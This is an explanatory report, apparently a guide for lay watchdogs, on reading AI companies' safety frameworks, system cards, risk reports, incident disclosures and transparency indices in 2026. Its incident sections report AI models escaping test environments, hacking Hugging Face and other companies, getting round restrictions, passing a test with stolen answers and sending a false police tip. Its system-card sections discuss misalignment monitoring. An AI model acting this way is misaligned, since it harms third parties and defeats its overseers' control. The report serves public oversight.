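On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety launched the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

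Signing the statement is not evidence of support for a pause, because the signatories included Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI development to go faster. The statement also did not visibly hurt the share sale, which raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The February revision gave the campaign a clear example of a withdrawn promise, but most of the campaign's case concerned what Anthropic was building.

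### When the wording changes and the conduct may not

Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not cover training, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Even so, someone who followed only the policy would have predicted the opposite. The timing does not show that the campaign caused the pause.

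In a similar earlier case, the Midas Project found in March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted several commitments from its website, apparently without announcing it. Anthropic had made these commitments in 2023 at the Biden administration's request, and they included sharing information about AI risks and research on bias, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. The Midas Project had proved the deletion and obtained a public answer, but to find out whether Anthropic shared less information afterwards, it would have needed records from the company or the intended recipients.

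Comparing versions also can't settle whether a revision was justified. Before April 2025, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and afterwards it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The old framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new one rates a model's abilities before them, so the change isn't clearly a retreat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and its treatment of misalignment inside the company much better, yet concluded that the document was not "much of a commitment". A log that recorded the revision only as "stronger" or "weaker" would have left out most of these details.

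Frequent revision makes this harder. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so criticism of version 3.0 may not apply to version 3.4. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. A watchdog should save the current text before the new one appears, then ask OpenAI which safeguards it will apply differently and from what date.

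## Test results and system cards

A threshold matters only once a company tests a model against it and reports the result. Companies put those results in system cards, some of which are as long as a book. Anthropic's card for its June 2026 models has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours. Anthropic published cards for two more versions by November.

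### What a current card contains

The latest of these cards covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply for access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the card in order, and his headings give a good idea of its structure:

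| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Training | A summary with no meaningful changes from earlier cards |
| 2. Anthropic's thresholds | Biological threats, automation of AI research, METR's report on the model, an update on misalignment |
| 3. Cybersecurity | The model's abilities in this field |
| 4. Safeguards | How the model deals with harmful requests |
| 5. Work as an agent | Malicious influence campaigns, and hidden instructions planted in material the model reads |
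| 6. Alignment | Honesty, cheating during training, escapes from test environments, testing by the UK's AI Security Institute |

The card also has an assessment of the model's own welfare. A watchdog with one afternoon should start with section 2, where Anthropic states which of its thresholds the model has crossed. It can then look for the passages on outside testing, which are in two sections. Mowshowitz has reviewed so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each, and a lay group can save time in the same way by comparing the latest card with the previous one.

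A system card can change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models begins with a list of corrections made two days after the release. Anthropic had labeled figures about Fable "Mythos" in three sections and had given the wrong setting for the model's best result on one test. It also added a credit for an outside group's contribution to a virology test. A public list of corrections is good practice, but a watchdog that quotes a figure should give the date of its copy and check the list before accusing anyone of a contradiction.

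### Which questions need an expert

A reader without technical training can check whether a system card exists, whether the company published it on time, and which version of the model it covers. The same reader can also check whether the company stated a threshold before the test, who outside the company tested the model, and for how long.

A reader without technical expertise usually can't tell whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure, whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, or what a low score means.

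Watchdogs can usefully ask about thresholds without technical training. For the system card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran a biology exercise in which people worked on difficult tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without that information, if the estimate rises to 25 days in the next card, an outsider will not be able to tell whether Anthropic should have acted.

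A watchdog should also check when the company set the threshold. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for revising a threshold, but a reader who compares a new result with an old threshold, or an old result with a new one, can reach the wrong conclusion.

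Readers can overestimate how much testing took place when a system card names an outside tester. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement. It ran only a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A lay reader can find all of this in METR's own account. It would be fair to say that METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and ran a few tests. Saying only that METR tested the model would be true but misleading.

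It is harder to judge whether ten days was enough. In its tests of the June models, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, which would have required harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Even a good tester's tasks can be too easy to find a model's limits, and a lay reader can't tell from a list of completed tests when that has happened.

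### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

One of the most successful lay campaigns on test results began with the question of whether a model card existed. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public for free and published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI is an activist group that wants a pause in AI development. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the missing card broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

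Google published its first safety report almost a month after the release, without mentioning any outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. Google published further technical reports through June but still did not name the testers or say whether any government had taken part.

PauseAI argued that Google's late report violated the spirit of one of the Seoul commitments, and that the company's silence about governments, even after reporters had asked, explicitly violated another. The second charge is stronger because it does not depend on how much delay is acceptable.

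PauseAI's UK members then emailed their members of Parliament. On 29 August the group published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). According to TIME, the signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, called on Google to clarify its commitment. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) gives the number as 63, so some probably signed late. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights, wrote there that it was important to "understand the timeline, know the identity of those who have tested it". A lay reader can ask about the timeline and the testers of any release.

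Press coverage of the campaign's letter also confirmed for the first time that Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Readers could not have learned this from Google's reports, which omitted it.

Google's defence is partly reasonable, because a company may change an experimental model within weeks and a full report would soon be out of date. But the public could use this model as freely as a finished product, and Google was advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". If Google knew the model well enough to publish those scores, it could have published a short account of its safety tests, marked as preliminary.

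The campaign based its case on a release date, a publication date and a missing list of names. None of this showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but the campaign did not need to show that.

### Which model was Deep Think?

The dispute over Google's February 2026 Deep Think update was about which model an existing report covered.

The update's jump in score over Gemini 3 Pro was on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that further evaluations had shown the update was "safe to launch". The two replies are compatible, but the second weakens the first. If Google thought the update needed more testing, the published tests of Gemini 3 Pro were only part of its evidence, and a watchdog could reasonably ask to see the rest.

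Comparing Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro weakens the case against Google. Deep Think is a mode that works on each question for longer, so it would probably score higher even if the underlying model had not changed. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would have been fairer. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure danger, although Google's promise to run new tests depended on a material increase in performance, not in risk.

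The Midas Project could only infer that users already had Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about how to read a rule, this dispute is about which model Deep Think was running on. Google knows the answer and could settle the dispute by disclosing it. Watchdogs can avoid such disputes by asking for the exact model version on the day of the release.

### What a score means

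Lay readers can check whether the report exists and covers the right model, but they can judge its contents with less certainty. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how three companies had reported their tests for chemical and biological dangers in spring 2025. Their examples match the three expert questions quite well.

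In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better than the old ones, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it still changes what the results seem to mean.

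OpenAI's report on its o3 model had a less visible problem, which would lead a lay reader to conclude that o3 was no more capable than the older o1. Both models scored 59% on a test about fixing faulty virology procedures, but OpenAI had asked them to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder form it recommends, in which models must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to reveal the difference.

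Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Without one, even expert readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan.

A lay reader can spot the first and third of these gaps by asking how people did on the test and what a typical question looked like. But the two identical virology scores would not have made a lay reader suspicious, and OpenAI could not have cited SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report.

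### Experts who agree for different reasons

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is separate from its system cards, is 186 pages long. In the part on misalignment, the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low because its models probably could not do much in secret, its training had probably not produced hidden and harmful goals, and its safeguards would probably stop serious harm.

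Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

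A headline such as "Outside experts agree risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out the most important part, which is why the risk is low. If good safeguards keep it low, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if the models are just not yet capable enough to do much harm, the conclusion becomes less secure with each more capable model.

METR had also read the internal version of the report, which included some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert could have understood the whole public report and still, like a lay reader, come away with too high an opinion of the monitoring, because the evidence needed to correct it was missing.

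Readers can at least check the terms a reviewer worked under. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In November, METR had much more access but could publish much less of what it saw. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

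In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. The public and private versions of the risk report help explain the disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too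 low.

Some weaknesses in a disclosure can be seen without technical expertise. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had access to private material, but anyone can see that the survey was small and that the people surveyed worked for the company.

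### STREAM and short summaries

Some of these gaps would close if companies reported their tests in a standard way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It is intended to be both rigorous and practical for companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each. STREAM grades the reporting of individual tests, whereas a transparency index grades a whole company.

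Reed and colleagues applied the checklist, which has 23 criteria once alternatives are combined, to the three reports from 2025. At least one report satisfied 16 of these criteria at least partly, and eight fully. Individual tests met far fewer. Google's best-reported test at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and OpenAI's 11 of 20. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. These were among the more detailed reports of the time, so the average report probably met fewer criteria.

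McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for expert reviewers, but a lay group could use part of it. These questions from the checklist need no laboratory experience:

- Does the report state which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability?
- Does it include an example question and answer?
- Does it name the exact version of the model tested?
- Does it give human scores, or explain why it has none?
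- Does it say how long the company had to interpret the results before release?
- Does it describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean?

The last question would have been useful for Anthropic's risk reports. Other criteria, such as whether the company described its methods in enough detail, are harder to apply. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three met to resolve differences, and in a few cases they had to take a majority vote. The checklist also covers only one kind of test in one field, and a company could satisfy every item with a test that misses the danger.

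A short summary for lay readers would solve a different problem, that few people will read 319 pages. Anthropic already puts an executive summary at the front of its cards, and the EU's code provides for public summaries in some cases. But "not yet by a factor of 2" shows that a short statement can be defensible and still mislead. METR's summary of its November review is a better model because it states in one sentence where METR agreed with Anthropic and where it did not. A useful summary of a system card would also need the exact model version, the threshold, the result and the names of the outside testers, with page numbers so readers could check them.

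The evidence that STREAM improves understanding is indirect, because Reed and colleagues scored documents and did not test readers. Their Gemini example gives good reason to think that human scores would change what people conclude, and this would be easy to test. Researchers could give one group Google's original chart and another group the chart with the experts' scores added, then ask both whether the model performs as well as a specialist. A similar trial could compare a one-page summary with the full card. It would need to include questions about what the company doesn't know, because a summary that made readers more confident but no more accurate would be worse than not reading the full card at all.

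## Incident reports

A system card covers tests that a company planned. If a model does something its developer didn't want, during a test or after release, a watchdog has to look for a record of it in other sources. These are confidential reports to an authority, accounts that companies publish by choice, and public databases that volunteers or researchers compile from the news.

| Channel | What a watchdog can see | When |
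|---|---|---|
| Report to Cal OES | An anonymised annual report that combines incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Nothing, unless someone chooses to disclose it | No set date |
| Company's own account | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Whenever the company chooses |
| News-based database | A summary with links to the news stories | After the first news story |

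### What each channel shows

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. State law requires Cal OES to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

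The annual report will contain even less, because Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety, and will cover only critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero would therefore not mean that no model had escaped from a test. From the same date, the attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures. If many employees had raised concerns, a watchdog would have good reason to ask why companies had reported no incidents.

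Watchdogs can file a report themselves through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Like developers, they have to explain why the incident qualifies, although they usually have far fewer facts. They should publish their own copy, because the state keeps its copy confidential.

In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The public does not know what OpenAI left out of the report.

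Companies' own accounts are usually the most detailed, but how soon they appear varies widely. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

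The best-known news-based database is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group the news stories about it under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects such stories automatically. A lay reader can search either one and follow the links to see whether something similar has happened before. But the databases miss incidents that the news hasn't covered. The Gemini incident, for example, could not have appeared in one until somebody outside the companies and the laboratory knew about it. The number of entries also rises when journalists pay more attention, so it is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

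One clear advantage of databases is that they can include incidents with no large developer behind them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting partly because researchers have shown that publicly available models running on local machines can power self-spreading malware. If someone released such malware, there might be no company with a duty to report it.

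### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone instructing them to. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, attributing the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" without naming a developer. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with its public models, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July and identified its models as the source.

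A lay reader could learn a good deal by comparing Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's. Hugging Face, the company that the models had attacked, published first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI wrote that the models were a combination "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so the reader could also have asked how many took part. Many people took OpenAI's wording to mean two models, but Bloomberg reported three.

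OpenAI disclosed the incident sooner than California's SB 53 would have required, had the law applied. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection later, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen near the end of the month at the earliest. OpenAI's voluntary account also included more than the four items on California's form. SB 53 would have added a legal duty to report and a penalty of up to $1 million for ignoring it, but the report would have been confidential, so the public would have learned nothing from it.

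### Why SB 53 did not cover it

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This surprised many people. The final law defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than some official descriptions of the bill, SB 53, suggested. A press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. A California Assembly committee analysis described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events".

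Its first category covers attacks on a model's weights that cause death or injury. The public accounts described an attack by OpenAI's models on another company's systems, not an attack on OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.

The next category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The conduct fits well because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm was far below the law's threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

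Loss of control also counts, but only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but again nobody was hurt.

The remaining category, a model's deception of its developer, does not require any harm but has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find each of them uncertain:

- **Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
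- **The exception for tests.** KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the statute supports them. It excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability.
- **Greater catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass harm. Someone could answer that a model that can break into one company unprompted might break into a more important one next time, but the law requires the incident to demonstrate a material increase in risk.

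A watchdog could have ruled out three of the four categories using the statute and the two companies' posts. Assessing the fourth, on deception, would have required records that only OpenAI had. Arnold and Llerena point out that an incident report is supposed to produce such information, so a company shouldn't have to establish it before anyone knows whether a report is due.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is also uncertain. Fischer and Presta note that the incident caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, so it arguably did not count as one. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI notified the EU anyway. If Benifei was right that officials learned of the incident from a blog post, the notice must have come afterwards.

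### What followed from the public accounts

OpenAI called for a stronger law within five weeks of its first post. On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quoted the company's view that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company also published a technical report on the incident and let METR investigate it. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

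On 4 September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois safety laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called on AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for the pace of development, with independent checks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them describing the models' behaviour as "a warning shot to us all". They said an agreement between companies should not replace government action.

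On the 18th, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks for a new definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers those that large developers had recently reported. Newsom's reference to these incidents in the order is unusually good evidence that public accounts affected policy. The incidents weren't his only reason, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) also mentions growing public alarm, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and calls from industry leaders for a slowdown.

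Watchdogs mostly explained the incident and the gap in the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode told KQED the incident was the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said people would call the same act by a foreign state "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Neither comment required access to OpenAI's systems. Arnold and Llerena's analysis required legal skill. They recommended that companies report loss of control even when it causes no harm. Newsom asked for something similar two months later, but he did not credit them or any watchdog.

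The Midas Project also made a new allegation that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest releases. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the claim on 14 September. The group had compared OpenAI's promise with what the company published, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex. The incident probably made the missing assessment more newsworthy, but the group could have made the same comparison without the incident.

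In this case, companies supplied the facts, watchdogs helped the public interpret them, and officials acted. Hugging Face published its account before anyone had publicly connected the intrusion to OpenAI, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would have published one if Hugging Face had not.

Newsom's agencies have since recommended wider incident reporting, among other safety proposals, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A wider definition of an incident alone would send more reports to Cal OES, but watchdogs still couldn't read them. Unless legislators also change the rules on publication, watchdogs would see an incident like this one only as part of a total in an annual report.

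### The case for confidentiality

California's legislators said they kept incident reports out of public records because publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The safety concern is strongest before the company fixes the weakness, when an attacker could still use a detailed account of it.

A longer-lasting concern is that companies will write less if anyone can use their words against them. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help other developers prevent a repeat, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI published an account,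 and California later subpoenaed and sued the company. A company that had kept quiet about a similar incident might have avoided both.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some consequences if it reports early and honestly. The proposal is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet on whether confidentiality makes AI companies report more. SB 53 reports have been confidential from the start, and the public does not know how many companies have filed. The annual report will not show whether confidentiality increases reporting, because nobody can count the incidents that companies failed to report.

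### The case for publication

Publishing one incident can reveal others. Matias and Zhang say that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A confidential report to one state agency would have been much less likely to prompt those searches. GovAI's list of how the public learned of the recent incidents includes independent research, AI companies, the companies their models had breached and government evaluators, but not mandatory reports.

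Outsiders also asked useful questions. Arnold and Llerena credit academics, policy specialists, sceptics and even employees of OpenAI's competitors with helping people understand the Hugging Face incident in its first days. Most of them were experts, but they could not have contributed if the account had gone only to an agency.

The timing of incident reports also matters to the people affected. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of about two months. Anthropic probably told them within 15 days of discovering the tip, so even a deadline like California's would not have addressed their complaint. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, which a watchdog can see only if the company publishes the dates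 of the incident, its detection and the notice.

Companies don't need perfect legal protection before they notify the public. California already requires them to tell people about certain data breaches, as KQED points out, even though these notices can lead to lawsuits. Companies have no comparable duty to tell people when a model escapes from a test.

### What aviation's reports suggest

Aviation has tried to meet both aims for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential, voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, then add many of the reports to a public database, often in the reporter's own words. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the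 person reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Three features of the system would suit AI incidents: an organisation other than the regulator receives the reports, people have a personal reason to file them, and the public can read individual accounts. California's plan lacks the last of these. An account still shows the sequence of events after the company's name is removed, but combining ten accounts into a total removes nearly everything a lay reader could learn from them.

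Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. If Cal OES had published an anonymous account of models under test breaking into a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026, anyone who followed the news would have known it was about OpenAI. A company that expected to be recognised might write as cautiously as if its name were on the report. NASA also does not verify most reports and warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is. The same warning would apply to voluntary reports about AI.

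But for the most serious events in aviation, such as accidents, the US National Transportation Safety Board publishes investigation reports that name the airline. AI regulators could make the same distinction. They could publish close calls some months later, with names and other identifying details removed, and require named accounts when a model affects someone outside the company. The Hugging Face incident would have required a named account.

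Some of the necessary definitions already exist. In October 2026, three US federal agencies issued voluntary guidance that defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It sets up channels for sharing information with the agencies, not the public, but a publisher of anonymised reports could use the same two definitions.

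Aviation's example suggests that a reporting system can offer both confidentiality and publication, though probably not in the same type of report. Anonymised accounts would work best for close calls that outsiders have never heard of. Removing the company's name would do little to protect it when the incident is already in the news.

### The minimum a lay reader needs

An incident report can be useful without any technical detail about how the model got out. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that the first accounts of the Hugging Face incident left open, and many of them need only a date, a name or a yes or no. With the dates from the Philadelphia case, they suggest these fields:

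| Field | On California's form? | What a lay reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, in plain words | Yes | Restate it correctly and compare it with news reports |
| When it began, when the company discovered it and when it ended | Only the date of the incident | See how long the problem went unnoticed |
| When the company told the people affected and the authorities | No | Check deadlines and find delays |
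| Every model involved, and whether each was public | Only whether it involved internal use | Find the right system card and framework |
| What the model was supposed to be doing | No | Tell a test from ordinary use |
| Who was affected, and whether the harm continues | No | Ask those people for their account |
| Who discovered it | No | See whether the company's own monitoring worked |
| Which safeguards were switched off or failed | No | Compare them with the company's promises |
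| Any similar earlier incidents | No | Judge whether the company had a warning |
| What the company has changed, and when it will resume | No | Check later whether it did so |
| What the company does not know yet | No | Know when to look for an update |

A company could answer most of these in a page. Some answers might appear in the "short and plain statement" on California's form, but the form does not require them. The field on safeguards needs care, since a company should not publish instructions for exploiting a weakness it has not fixed. It could write "monitoring did not detect the model's activity" without explaining how the model avoided detection.

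The field on earlier incidents would have been especially useful in July. The day before its post about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after that model escaped its test environment and posted on a public website. A reader who saw only the Hugging Face post could have thought the incident was isolated.

Companies will rarely have every answer in the first few days, so the report should include a date for the next update. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but does not require them to. An early report with gaps is better than a complete one that arrives months later. OpenAI acknowledged this after the Medicare breach, when it apologised to Australia for not sharing preliminary findings before it finished its internal investigation.

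## Transparency indices and scorecards

A transparency index lets a consumer group give a short answer when a reporter asks which AI company is the most secretive. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, look for answers in each company's documents, and add up the results to get a score that anyone can quote. An index covers everything a company discloses about a model, while the Dublin lab's grades for EU summaries and the Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker each cover one kind of document.

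The best-known index is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model"). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and the effects of that use.

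The team asks each company to answer all the questions in a written report. If an important company declines, the team compiles the report from public sources. Two researchers score every answer separately and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they made 1,300 scoring decisions and agreed on 89% of them before discussion. Each company then receives its draft scores with the reasons and has a week to respond.

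For the companies that declined, the researchers also searched company documents with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. A watchdog could use an agent the same way, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference.

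### One question from document to score

Indicator 3 covers whether a company discloses the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Meta 1 point for this, citing the company's page of instructions for website owners. On that page, Meta names its crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and explains how to block it with robots.txt.

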